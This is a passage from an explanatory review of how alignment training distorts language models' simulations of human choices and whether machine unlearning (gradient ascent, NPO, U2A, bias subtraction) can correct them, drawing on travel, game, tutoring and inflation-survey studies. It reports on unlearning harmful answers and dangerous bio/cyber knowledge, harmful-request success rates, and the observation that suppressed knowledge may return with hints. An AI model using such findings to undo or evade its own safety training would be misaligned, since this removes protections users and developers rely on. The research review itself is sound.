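How researchers extract a prediction also matters. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of survey questions, moral dilemmas and other tasks. Aligned models did far better when asked to state what percentage of a group would choose each answer than when the researchers read the token probabilities. With token probabilities, many scored worse than a guess that all answers are equally popular. Shapira and colleagues read token probabilities from both kinds of model, which may have handicapped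 the aligned ones. This handicap cannot fully explain their result, since it also applied to the lotteries, but the margin of 213 to 22 might shrink if aligned models could state their predictions.

### How a reward tilts probabilities

Shapira and colleagues explain their results with a formula that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived for a common form of alignment training. Developers adjust the model to earn a high reward (the predicted rating of an answer) and penalise it for straying from the base model:

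maximise average reward − β × distance from the base model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. β is the price of moving away. Suppose that the only options are to cooperate or defect, that the base model cooperates with probability p, and that the aligned model is to cooperate with probability q. The quantity to maximise is then

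q × r(cooperate) + (1 − q) × r(defect) − β × [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + (r(cooperate) − r(defect)) / β

Training thus adds the reward advantage, divided by β, to the log-odds of cooperating. For any number of options, the same result reads

aligned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β)

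where ∝ means that the products still have to be rescaled to add up to one.

If a base model cooperates 40 per cent of the time, its odds of cooperating are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. With a reward advantage of 1 for cooperating and a β of 0.5, the tilt multiplies those odds by exp(2), about 7.4. The new odds are 4.9, so the aligned model cooperates 83 per cent of the time.

The results for individual pairs do not fit a reward advantage that is the same in every situation. If it were the same, subtracting a constant, such as 2, from the log-odds would restore the base model's predictions, and alignment would leave the order of those predictions unchanged. But in bargaining, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of 0.39 with human decisions, while the aligned version had a correlation of −0.27, meaning that it tended to predict acceptance where people refused.

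So the reward must depend on the situation, which the formula allows. An invented example shows what can happen. Raters may care little whether someone returns a favour, since most people do, but may warmly approve of forgiving a betrayal. With β at 0.5 again:

| Partner's last move | Base model cooperates | Reward advantage of cooperating | Aligned model cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 0.5 | 86% |
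| Defected | 10% | 2 | 86% |

The base model retaliates, but the aligned model no longer does. Adding a constant to its predictions can't restore the retaliation, because the aligned model now predicts the same thing in both situations. This is a slope error, like the one that remained after recalibration in the toll example. The tilt would explain these results, but Shapira and colleagues did not measure rewards, so they did not observe it.

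### Why the answers become less varied

Only the penalty on distance keeps the model's answers varied. Korbak and colleagues show that without it, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the highest-reward answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A small β has nearly the same effect. In the example that began at 40 per cent, a β of 0.1 would raise cooperation to 99.99 per cent. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that in practice, without the penalty, a model's answers kept becoming less varied as training went on.

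Developers sometimes want less variety in a model's output. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model trained on mathematics may become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes, while its correct solutions remain as diverse as before. But people make mistakes, so a simulated population that has stopped making them is inaccurate.

Hu and colleagues measured both the harm and the benefit of alignment by comparing 13 base models with their aligned versions. On their scale, 100 is a perfect match to the human answers and 0 is no better than treating all answers as equally popular. When people nearly all agreed, alignment raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the aligned models did worse than the base models. Using a statistical decomposition, the researchers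 attributed a gain of 6.46 points to the direct effect of the training, probably through better understanding of the instructions, and a loss of 1.74 points to less varied answers. On average, alignment helped with these single questions, and an aligned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the highest score, 40.8.

Binz and colleagues also found that aligned models' most likely answer matched the most common human answer less often than before alignment. Being too certain would not cause this on its own, so the damage goes beyond lost variety.

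### What it would take to undo the tilt

On paper, reversing the formula is simple:

base probability ∝ aligned probability × exp(−reward/β)

In the worked example, dividing the odds of cooperation, 4.9, by 7.4 returns cooperation to 40 per cent, but it is hard to know what number to divide by. An unlearning run that goes on too long might divide by 7.4 twice, which would leave cooperation at 8 per cent.

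Developers rarely publish the reward, but the two models together reveal it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used method of alignment training, rearranges the formula to give

reward = β × log(aligned probability / base probability) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Here the log-odds are 1.59 in the aligned model and −0.41 in the base model. The difference is 2, and multiplying it by β recovers the reward advantage of 1.

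This calculation needs the base model's probabilities, and anyone who has those could use the base model instead. The base model would need careful prompting, because base models gave the permitted answers less than 10 per cent of their probability when a bare "Answer:" replaced the unfinished code. Recovering the reward would be worthwhile only to someone who wanted to undo part of the tilt, as the 2024 proposal requires. If the reward is the sum of a part that favours refusing dangerous requests and a part that favours cooperation, comparing the models reveals only the sum, and an unlearning method has to use its forget set to separate the two parts.

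The forget set would also have to cover the right situations. In the example with the betrayed player, examples of returned favours would call for a small correction, and examples of forgiveness would call for one four times as large. A modeller who collected mostly examples of returned favours would leave the lack of retaliation in place.

A strong tilt may be impossible to reverse. With a β of 0.05, the probability of defecting falls from 60 per cent to about three in a billion, so a tiny error in that number would ruin the reconstruction. The formula also describes the end point of one kind of training. Real training usually stops before that point and includes other stages, such as imitating example answers, so even with a known reward the reconstruction would be only approximate.

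### From predicting a choice to simulating a person

A model that predicts the next decision well may still make a poor simulated agent. In the 120-pair study, the models always predicted from what the real players had done so far. In a simulation, a model works from what the simulated players have done, including its own mistakes.

Small errors can grow in this way. Suppose that people cooperate 70 per cent of the time after their partner cooperated and 10 per cent after a defection. If two such players meet and keep reacting to each other's last move, the cooperation rate c settles where

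c = 0.10 + 0.60 × c

which gives 25 per cent. A model that is five points too high in both situations, at 75 and 15 per cent, looks like an excellent predictor. Two agents built from it settle at 37.5 per cent, so the error has more than doubled. Agents like the aligned ones in the table above would cooperate 86 per cent of the time for ever.

*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) tested language models on players who followed known rules. GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner predicted the next move well when they saw the true history, but made more errors when they had to continue the game on their own. The study also found that a model could reproduce how often each move occurred without following the rule that produced the moves. Nobody has yet had the models in the 120 pairs continue games on their own and compared the results with human games. The base models are the better candidates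 for such a simulation because they predicted human choices better than the aligned models, but this does not show that their simulated games would match human ones.

### Which simulations would gain from removing alignment?

All 120 pairs consist of models with published parameters, because developers of closed models seldom release the base versions. The largest model has 72 billion parameters, so we do not know how much alignment distorts the strongest models. Greater ability alone does not seem to solve the prediction problem. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), models predicted people's choices in one game from the same people's choices in other games. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average error of 25.9, compared with 27.9 for a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters.

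Everyone in the repeated games played against a language model. Participants in the matrix games knew that this was possible, while those in the other games saw only a name such as "Alice". The participants may have behaved as they would with a person, but the models may not have played as a person would, and people do not learn to retaliate against someone who never provokes them. The participants also chose between only two or three options, whereas decisions such as when to leave for work or how far to drive for cheaper groceries involve a continuous range.

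With those reservations, the results suggest that whether a base or an aligned model better predicts travel behaviour depends on the kind of choice. A traveller who makes a single choice between a train and a car by price and duration, with no opponent, is in much the same position as someone choosing between two described lotteries. Aligned models usually predicted lottery choices better, so an unlearning step that perfectly restored the base model would make many simulations worse. A commuter who has been stuck at the same bottleneck for three weeks, and is deciding whether to leave earlier or let others give way, is closer to a player in the tenth round of a repeated game. Base models predicted those players better, and alignment may well have removed the stubbornness and retaliation that the planner needs to see.

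Both decisions can occur in a single simulated day. Removing "alignment values" from all of an agent's choices would then improve some and make others worse. The modeller therefore has to find out which choices are distorted before deciding what the model should unlearn.

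## Unlearning harmful behaviour: the methods the proposal relies on

The travel proposal would have the model unlearn the tendency behind distorted choices once a modeller has identified them. For a method, Liu, Yang and Yin cite *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023), one of the first attempts to remove a behaviour from a large language model. That paper deals with answers that nobody wants in any circumstances, unlike the distorted choices a planner needs to correct.

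### Training on bad examples alone

Preference training needs good answers, often written by people, as well as bad ones. Yao and colleagues wanted a cheaper method for developers who have only bad answers, which can be collected from user complaints or by prompting the model to produce them. They argued that these developers should stop the harmful answers first, even if the model then produces nonsense, because a user can lose trust after a single bad answer.

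Each training step changes the parameters θ like this:

new θ = θ − ε₁ × ∇L_forget − ε₂ × ∇L_random − ε₃ × ∇L_normal

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss L fastest, so subtracting it from the parameters lowers L. The three ε are adjustable weights.

- L_forget is the ordinary loss on the harmful answers with its sign reversed. This is gradient ascent, the reversed training described earlier.
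- L_random is the ordinary loss on irrelevant answers. The model learns to answer a question about hurting people with a sentence that belongs to some harmless question.
- L_normal measures how far the model's probabilities on harmless questions have drifted from those of the original model.

The experiments tested this on two OPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With all three terms, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to new harmful prompts fell from 51.5 to 3 per cent. In a second application, the models were trained on a Harry Potter novel and then made to unlearn it. Before unlearning, Llama 2 reproduced the book too closely in 81 per cent of attempts to extract it, compared with 1 per cent afterwards. The third application was reducing hallucination, and false answers to new misleading questions fell from 45.5 to 8.5 per cent.

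After unlearning, models often replaced the bad output with useless text. In the Harry Potter test, the replacement was mostly a single text character repeated. Output like this would not help a planner, who needs simulated commuters to give usable answers to questions about the bus. In the hallucination test, the misleading questions came from one dataset and the ordinary ones from another, so the model only had to tell the two kinds of question apart.

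### The claim about computing time

Yao and colleagues report that unlearning achieved better alignment than full preference training in 2 per cent of the computing time. They made the comparison on the smallest model, OPT-1.3B, with 200 prompts of each kind:

| | Harmful answers, prompts used in training | Harmful answers, new prompts | Variety of wording, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 53% | 0.80 |
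| Full preference training | 4% | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Unlearning without random answers | 1% | 3% | 0.10 |
| Unlearning with random answers | 6% | 7% | 0.82 |
| Unlearning with a stock refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.82 |

Variety is the share of distinct tokens in the output. Unlearning without random answers beat preference training on harmfulness, but it mostly produced blanks. Unlearning with random answers roughly tied with preference training, since the gap between 7 and 7.5 per cent is one answer out of 200. Using "I can't assist it" as the replacement gave few harmful answers and readable text, but it requires the developer to tell the model what to say instead. Unlearning does save time for a developer who only wants the harmful answers to stop, but the original model's other faults remain.

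In these experiments, after about 200 batches of gradient ascent alone, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, yet the model still insulted people. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, by which time its answers to ordinary questions were nonsense too. The loss measures the probability of particular wordings, and the model could still produce other offensive ones. So a modeller cannot tell from the loss on the forget set alone what the simulated travellers now choose.

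### Why gradient ascent can wreck a model

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible answer a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. If p is the probability of the answer to be forgotten and z is its score, then

d(log p) / dz = 1 − p

Each step of gradient ascent lowers an answer's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Ordinary training raises the score by the same amount, so its steps shrink as p approaches one. Gradient ascent lowers p, so its steps grow, with 1 − p rising from 0.5 when the answer has a probability of 50 per cent to 0.99 when it has fallen to 1 per cent. The steps are therefore largest when there is almost nothing left to forget, and since all answers depend on the same parameters, the damage spreads to everything else.

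Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse" and demonstrate it on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, with a chat version of Llama 2. When the task was to forget 1 per cent of the authors, the sixth step of gradient ascent brought the model closest to one that had never seen them, and further steps made it drastically worse. A developer could stop at the sixth step, but the best stopping point varied from case to case, and the researchers found no pattern.

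### Negative preference optimization

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), the alignment method that recovers a reward from two models' probabilities. DPO trains on pairs of answers, one good and one bad, and minimises

L_DPO = −(1/β) × log σ( β log[π(good)/π_ref(good)] − β log[π(bad)/π_ref(bad)] )

where π is a probability in the model under training, π_ref is the same probability in the starting model, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a positive constant. A forget set contains no good answers, so Zhang and colleagues drop the first term inside the brackets. After doubling the loss, which only changes the step size, and writing π for π(bad), they get

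L_NPO = −(2/β) × log σ( −β log[π/π_ref] ) = (2/β) × log( 1 + (π/π_ref)^β )

Differentiating this with respect to log π gives

weight = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

Gradient ascent always has a weight of 1. NPO takes the same step multiplied by this weight, which also equals 1 at the start, when π = π_ref. Once the answer is ten times less likely than at the start, the weight for β = 1 is 2 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 0.18:

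| Probability of the answer relative to the start | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| A tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| A hundredth | 0.02 | 0.77 |

The brake weakens as β gets smaller, and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent as β approaches zero. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance the parameters move grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Of the methods they tested on TOFU, only NPO combined with a retain set made the model convincingly forget 10 per cent of the authors while largely keeping it useful. Training models to say "I don't know" made them say it about common knowledge as well.

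The length of an answer matters to a planner because the answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. A 20-word answer becomes ten times less likely when the probability of each word falls by only 11 per cent. NPO would therefore start to weaken its updates after a much smaller drop in each word's probability for a paragraph praising trams than for the single word "tram".

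Researchers have since applied negative preference optimisation (NPO) to behaviours such as refusing requests and deceiving users. But NPO only slows the fall in the probability of the answer being unlearned. Its loss is still lowest when that probability is zero, and Zhang and colleagues state the aim as making it as small as possible.

### Choosing which bad examples to unlearn

Yao and colleagues treated every harmful answer as worth unlearning. In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by drawing 150 groups of 32 bad answers and having Llama 2 unlearn each group separately. They scored the results with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The score rose after unlearning some groups and fell after others.

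Their explanation is that unlearning an example helps only if the change in parameters that makes it less likely also raises the reward. Two equally rude answers can differ in this respect, since one may share its wording with many useful answers. Feng and colleagues therefore built a procedure, U2A, that estimates the benefit of unlearning each example, picks the most useful ones and gives each a weight. On one of their measures of how often harmful requests succeed, Llama 2 scored as follows:

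| | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 84% |
| Retrained without the bad answers | 60% |
| Gradient ascent on all the bad answers | 79% |
| Gradient ascent with U2A | 11% |
| NPO on all the bad answers | 84% |
| NPO with U2A | 83% |

The model with 11 per cent showed the stronger effect, but it also became worse at predicting ordinary text. NPO did almost nothing here, with or without selection, so a method gentle enough to protect a model can also leave the behaviour in place.

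The retrained model, which is the standard for exact unlearning, did much worse than the best approximate method. No method removes a document's influence better than retraining without it, but the model can still learn a behaviour from the rest of the training data, just as it can still learn what Spiderman looks like.

When the aim was helpfulness, the results depended on the model. Although DPO had good answers to learn from, gradient ascent with U2A earned a higher reward than DPO on Llama 3 (1.1 against −0.3), but a lower one on Llama 2 (−7.2 against −6.7). Adding good answers to U2A improved it further. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model also needs to learn what to generate, because knowing only what to avoid leaves too many possibilities open.

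U2A might suit a simulation better than the other methods because it uses an external score to choose its examples. A modeller could replace the reward with a measure of how closely the simulated choices match a travel survey, and U2A would then unlearn only the examples whose removal improved that match. Feng and colleagues did not try this.

### Toxicity needs a different method from dangerous knowledge

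A liking for public transport is a disposition, and methods designed to remove facts may not work on it. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared the two kinds of target in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using toxic language as the disposition and knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks as the facts.

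To remove dangerous knowledge, they adapted a method that scrambles the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Training pushes these activations towards a random direction when the model processes dangerous text, and keeps them as they were when it processes Wikipedia text. The same objective reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent when applied to toxic language.

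For toxicity, they first trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell toxic from harmless text using the activations at one layer of the network. The probe gives a direction d that distinguishes the two. They did this at nine layers, because the direction changes considerably from layer to layer, and then minimised

L_forget = sum over the nine layers of (activation · d)²

This reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 per cent. In Llama 3.1, altering only one or two layers had almost no effect.

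Unlearning produced modest gains and carried a real risk of destroying the model's general knowledge. A combined score, which multiplies success at unlearning by the general knowledge that remains, rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on Llama and by only 0.02 or 0.03 on the other three models. The method for unlearning knowledge improved the score on those three but reduced it to 0.00 on Llama, the score for a model whose general knowledge is no better than guessing.

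Unlike gradient ascent and NPO, this method has a stopping point, because the squared term reaches zero once the activation has no component along d. But that point is defined by the network's internal geometry, so reaching it doesn't guarantee that the simulation matches real behaviour. If someone built a probe for enthusiasm about buses and reduced that component to zero, the simulated travellers might take the bus on 5 per cent of trips or on 35, and only a comparison with real travellers would show whether the rate was realistic.

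### Stereotypes, where the target is not zero

Work on social bias comes closer to what a planner needs, because researchers want a model to prefer a stereotyped sentence to its opposite about half the time, rather than never.

Dige, Arneja and colleagues (2024), in *Can Machine Unlearning Reduce Social Bias in Language Models?*, did this by subtraction. They first trained a copy of the model on prejudiced sentences to make it more biased, then took the change in its parameters and applied it in reverse to the original:

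new θ = θ_original − λ × (θ_biased − θ_original)

λ sets the strength of the unlearning. In an early version of the study, *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 preferred the stereotyped sentence in 66.7 per cent of pairs before unlearning and in 58.8 per cent with λ at 0.6. This closed nearly half of the gap to the 50 per cent target, with little loss of ability. With λ at 1, the figure fell to about 55 per cent, but accuracy on common-sense questions dropped from 59 to 52 per cent.

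Another method, which changed only the parameters that seemed most involved in the bias, did more damage. Llama 2's score on a trivia test fell from 62 to 49 per cent at the chosen setting and to zero at a stronger one, where the model wrote strings of the letters A and B. Dige and colleagues say that it is unclear when to stop with this method.

Dige and colleagues report a 25.5 per cent reduction in bias for Llama 2 in the published version of their study and 11.8 per cent in the early version. The figures are not comparable because they measured bias with a different dataset in each version. In the published version, they also found subtraction about as effective as DPO and easier to adjust, because a developer can change λ without retraining.

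Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, had the opposite problem. Their method, BiasUnlearn, applies NPO to stereotyped sentences and ordinary training to their opposites. Both push the model in the same direction, so it can pass the 50 per cent mark and acquire the reverse prejudice. To prevent this, they measure the bias throughout training. When the score for one type of bias, such as gender, falls below 50, they swap its forget set and retain set, which reverses the direction of training.

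This lowered the score from 67.7 to 51.7 per cent on Llama 3 and from 65.2 to 49.9 per cent on Mistral, with hardly any loss of ability. In a test on the older GPT-2, removing the penalty for drift lowered the score to 43, and leaving out the few opposite examples that the researchers normally mix into the forget set lowered it to 45. DPO also kept pushing the score below 50 unless they controlled it closely. Ordinary fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotyped and opposite sentences seldom pushed it below 50, but removed less of the bias.

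BiasUnlearn shows that NPO can move a model towards a target proportion if someone measures that proportion throughout training and reverses the training when necessary. The comparison with travel is limited in two ways. First, the researchers chose a target of one half as a standard of fairness and needed no data to set it, whereas the share of people who take the bus varies by city, income and weather. Second, the researchers conclude that the stereotypes came from pretraining, because Mistral scored 65.2 both before and after instruction tuning and a correction learned on the base model also worked on the aligned one. The travel proposal concerns values that alignment training is supposed to have added.

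### Erasing a behaviour or calibrating its frequency

Every answer in Yao and colleagues' forget set was wrong on its own, but a simulation can contain too many public transport trips without any single trip being wrong. If 20 per cent of real travellers use public transport and 40 per cent of simulated ones do, half of the simulated public transport trips are surplus, but there is no way to tell which half. A forget set made up of these trips would therefore train the model to unlearn correct behaviour along with the excess.

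Gradient ascent does not stop at the correct share, as the earlier example of bus commuters showed, and neither does NPO. For a single kind of traveller who chooses public transport with probability p, the table gives the push at each stage, meaning how strongly a training step lowers the log-odds of that choice. The push is 1 − p for gradient ascent and (1 − p) times the weight for NPO, with β = 1 and a starting probability of 40 per cent. For ordinary fine-tuning on travel diaries in which 20 per cent of trips use public transport, it is p − 0.20.

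| Current probability | Gradient ascent | NPO | Fine-tuning on diaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.17 | −0.16 |

NPO slows down as it passes 20 per cent, so it is at least easier to stop by hand than gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on the diaries stops at 20 per cent and raises the figure again if it is below that.

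A penalty for drift can create a stopping point. Yao and colleagues applied theirs to harmless questions only, where it would not restrain the answers about buses, but a modeller could apply it to the travel questions as well. If the original probability is p₀ and the penalty has weight λ, gradient ascent comes to rest where the two forces balance:

(1 − p) + λ(p − p₀) = 0, so p = (λp₀ − 1) / (λ − 1)

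With p₀ at 40 per cent and λ at 4, the result is exactly 20 per cent. But with the same λ, a student who took the bus 70 per cent of the time would take it 60 per cent of the time, and a suburban driver who took it 25 per cent of the time would never take it. The average could be right even if the simulation had lost every occasional passenger, the group a fare cut is most likely to attract.

The modeller might instead use the real diaries as the retain set and keep the forget term. The same formula applies, with the diaries' 20 per cent in place of p₀. At a λ of 10, the bus share settles at 11 per cent. It approaches 20 per cent only as λ becomes so large that the forget term no longer matters. Once the modeller has data on what people really choose, a forget term that makes bus trips unlikely introduces error.

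Dige and colleagues' subtraction method needs less data. A planner who knows only the city's overall share could make a copy of the model that chooses buses even more often, subtract the change, and adjust λ until the simulated share is 20 per cent. But the simple recalibration in the toll example also needs only that one share, so subtraction is worth the trouble only if it also corrects the response to prices. The bias experiments count preferences between fixed sentences, so they include no variable like price whose effect could be checked.

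## Two simulations that have used unlearning: novice students and survey households

Two research groups have used unlearning to make simulated people more realistic, though neither studied travel. In March 2026, Song, Guo and Lin made a language model forget parts of the programming language Python so that it could play a beginner. In the 2026 working paper *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, Dalloul and Pfeifer made a model forget inflation statistics so that its simulated households would stop giving nearly identical answers. Pfeifer describes this experiment in *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026). The experiment also tested how the simulated households react to new information, which the work on stereotypes could not do.

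### A beginner who knows too much

Students may learn a subject more deeply when they teach it to someone else. Educational software can provide a "teachable agent" as the pupil, which makes a beginner's mistakes and improves as the student explains. Song, Guo and Lin wanted a language model to play this role.

The easy way to simulate a novice student is to prompt the model to "act like a novice". But the model can still produce the correct explanation, and the instruction has to suppress it in every reply. If each reply independently had a 5 per cent chance of revealing expert knowledge, a dialogue with 20 replies would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one slip (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice, a slip also stays in the text that the model continues, which makes further slips more likely.

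Song and his co-authors attribute the leak to models being trained to be broadly capable. Alignment training may also contribute, since raters prefer correct and helpful answers. Unlearning Python removes only the first cause, so a model that has forgotten how loops work may still try to explain them.

### Training towards wrong answers

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about Python, with 903 to forget, 441 to retain and 730 for testing. For the questions to forget, they trained the model to match a target distribution (the "teacher") built from the wrong answers.

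This differs from gradient ascent, which only makes an answer less likely. Suppose that a question has four options and B is correct. A target might give B a probability of zero and each of the others one third. The standard loss for matching a target t with the model's probabilities p is

loss = −[t(A) log p(A) + t(B) log p(B) + t(C) log p(C) + t(D) log p(D)]

It is lowest when p equals t, so the training has a stopping point. The target can also give the correct answer a probability above zero. If 40 per cent of real beginners choose B and 35 per cent choose A, a developer can use those figures in t. A planner could do the same with the shares of commuters who drive and take the bus, though the method then amounts to fine-tuning on human data.

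The original model answered about 85 per cent of the test questions correctly. As the researchers increased the share of knowledge to be forgotten from 10 to 50 per cent, accuracy fell from about 75 per cent to below 50 per cent, so they could simulate a weaker or stronger pupil by choosing how much to remove.

### Are these a beginner's mistakes?

The experiment shows that the model made more mistakes, but not that these were the mistakes real beginners make. Song and his co-authors examined the dialogues and found partial misconceptions after light unlearning and more persistent misunderstandings after heavier unlearning, which they take as a sign of disrupted concepts rather than random noise. They did not compare the errors with those of people learning Python, and they say that studies with people are a necessary next step.

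One example concerns a Python command that links a new error message to the original one, so that the programmer can see both and locate the fault more easily. After 10 per cent unlearning, the agent chose the option in which the command hides the original error to improve security. It then explained fluently that hiding error messages keeps sensitive information from attackers.

The explanation expands on the wording of the wrong option, which already mentioned security. The mistake is believable, but many beginners would never have heard of the command and would say so or guess. Unlearning removed the fact but left the assistant's confident manner, which may be as unrealistic in a simulated beginner as the knowledge was.

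Accuracy alone also cannot show whether the forgetting stayed within the chosen topics. Suppose that half the test questions concern forgotten concepts, that the agent guesses among four options on those, and that it still gets 85 per cent of the rest right. Its overall accuracy would be

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 85% = 55%

A score below 50 per cent would then mean that the agent had also become worse at the retained topics, or that it did worse than guessing on the forgotten ones. Training towards wrong answers can cause worse-than-guessing scores, but a model that reliably avoids the right answer must still be able to recognise it, so it has not really forgotten the topic. Scoring the two groups of topics separately would show which had happened.

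Song, Guo and Lin report that unlearning produced more novice-like responses than prompt-only baselines, but they list a comparison with prompt-based methods, with and without worked examples, as future work. They tested one model on one academic subject. Their results are good evidence that unlearning can lower a model's competence by degrees, but much weaker evidence that it does so more realistically than a well-written prompt.

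### When relearning is the purpose

A developer who removes private data wants the removal to be permanent, but a teachable agent would be useless if it could never relearn what it had forgotten. Song and his co-authors therefore treated relearning as a desired ability and tested for it.

The researchers tried two ways of restoring the knowledge they had removed. They retrained the model on the original questions and answers, and separately had a second language model coach the agent by correcting its mistakes and explaining the concepts over many rounds of dialogue. Both methods recovered part of the lost accuracy, but coaching gave steadier gains, particularly when 10 to 30 per cent of the knowledge had been removed. The agent missing 10 per cent began to improve within the first few rounds, while those missing 30 and 50 per cent had long stretches of low accuracy with an occasional correct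 answer.

In the error-message example, the agent chose the right option after coaching and explained it correctly. But it was answering the same question again and had the coach's feedback, so it may have repeated the explanation without learning anything it could use elsewhere. A new question about the same concept would be a better test.

The agent might also recover the unlearned knowledge too easily. If unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, a vague hint might bring it back, and a poor explanation would seem to have worked. Song, Guo and Lin suggest assessing human students by how much the agent learns from them, so a student could get credit for knowledge that was already in the model. Having the coach give deliberately bad explanations would test for this, since an agent that improves as much from bad explanations as from good ones isn't learning from the teaching.

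Simulated commuters pose the opposite problem. They need to learn that a road is congested or that a new tram is fast, but they shouldn't relearn an excessive preference for buses that a planner has removed. In Liu, Yang and Yin's travel framework, the program puts each agent's recorded experiences back into the prompt each day. If dialogue alone can revive unlearned knowledge of Python, three weeks of these records might revive an unlearned preference. A correction therefore needs checking at the end of a simulation as well as at the start.

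### Households that all expect 3 per cent

Central banks ask households how much they expect prices to rise, because these expectations can affect what people buy and the wages they ask for. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York does this monthly in its Survey of Consumer Expectations. In 2020 the median answer for the year ahead was about 3 per cent. Dalloul and Pfeifer prompted Llama 3 to answer as people with realistic profiles, and its median answer was also about 3 per cent.

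That figure is easy to match. *Three Stylized Facts About Inflation Expectations During the 2021-23 Inflation Surge* (Armantier, Koşar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median stayed at around 2.8 per cent from 2014 to 2021, then rose by more than four percentage points by June 2022. A program that always answered 3 per cent would have been close for those eight years and then missed the rise.

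The individual answers were far less realistic. Ninety-five per cent of simulated respondents gave answers within a range two percentage points wide, whereas the real answers in 2020 ranged from about −25 to +27 per cent. Dalloul and Pfeifer compared five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with three surveys. In the human surveys, between 44 and 70 per cent of respondents were more than three points away from the most common answer, compared with almost none in the simulated surveys.

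More detailed profiles based on census data did not help. Neither did telling the model that it knew nothing after a certain date, or asking it not to look up statistics. Dalloul and Pfeifer think this is probably because the models were pretrained on official inflation tables and press reports about the surveys. When asked what inflation a plumber in Ohio expects, for example, the model reproduces the published average from its training data.

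### What the model had to forget

The forget set consisted of the monthly consumer price index, the official measure of inflation, and the average expectations published from the New York Fed and University of Michigan surveys. It is much closer to the original idea of unlearning than a forget set of rude or biased answers, because it contains identifiable published data that the model had probably read.

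Dalloul and Pfeifer applied gradient ascent and NPO separately to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using the version trained to follow instructions. For the retain set they used survey microdata, meaning records of individual respondents and not averages. The answers for 2020 changed as follows:

| | Exactly the most common answer | More than 3 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 92% | 0% |
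| After gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| After NPO | 37% | 43% |
| Survey respondents | | 44% |

Dalloul and Pfeifer express the last column as "tail accuracy", which is how close the simulated share comes to the human one. Gradient ascent scored 97 per cent and NPO 98. The measure treats expectations of 7 and 27 per cent inflation alike, because both are more than three points away. The full curves still differed from the human one, as both unlearned models' answers remained more concentrated and their averages had moved slightly too high.

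Even so, the change is large. No prompt produced any answers in the outer range, whereas both unlearning methods raised the share of answers there to almost exactly the human level.

### Where the variety came from

Making the most common answer less likely cannot by itself explain this result. If training lowers only the score of that answer, the model shares the freed probability among the other answers in proportion to what they already had. Suppose that the original model gave the most common answer 92 per cent of the probability and all answers more than three points away 0.1 per cent. Removing the most common answer completely would raise the outer share to

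0.1 / (100 − 92) = 1.25%

Something else must have raised it to 43. Losing the statistics may have changed which inflation rates the model treats as plausible, but the retain set could also be responsible. If its records included inflation expectations, the model was trained on answers that varied as widely as people's do. Such training can be enough without unlearning, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on large sets of human survey answers brings the variety of a model's answers close to the human level. The match would be even less impressive if the records came from the survey used for scoring. Training another copy on the retain set alone would separate the two effects, but the published comparison covers only the original model and the two unlearned ones.

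Another possibility is that gradient ascent damaged the model. The experiments on harmful answers showed that it can make a model's output erratic, and erratic answers are varied. Random numbers between −25 and 27 would also include many far from 3.

The memorised statistics may not be the main reason simulated respondents bunch together. Li (2025) asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, including the 8-billion-parameter one, about abortion and unauthorised immigration, and also found severe bunching. A model cannot get a respondent's opinion on abortion from a memorised price index. Li hypothesises that models favour the most common answer because it is the most likely to be correct. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) also reports that separately run agents fall back on a default answer, and recommends having the model estimate the whole distribution before answers are assigned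 to the agents. Alignment training may add to the problem because it can narrow a model's answers.

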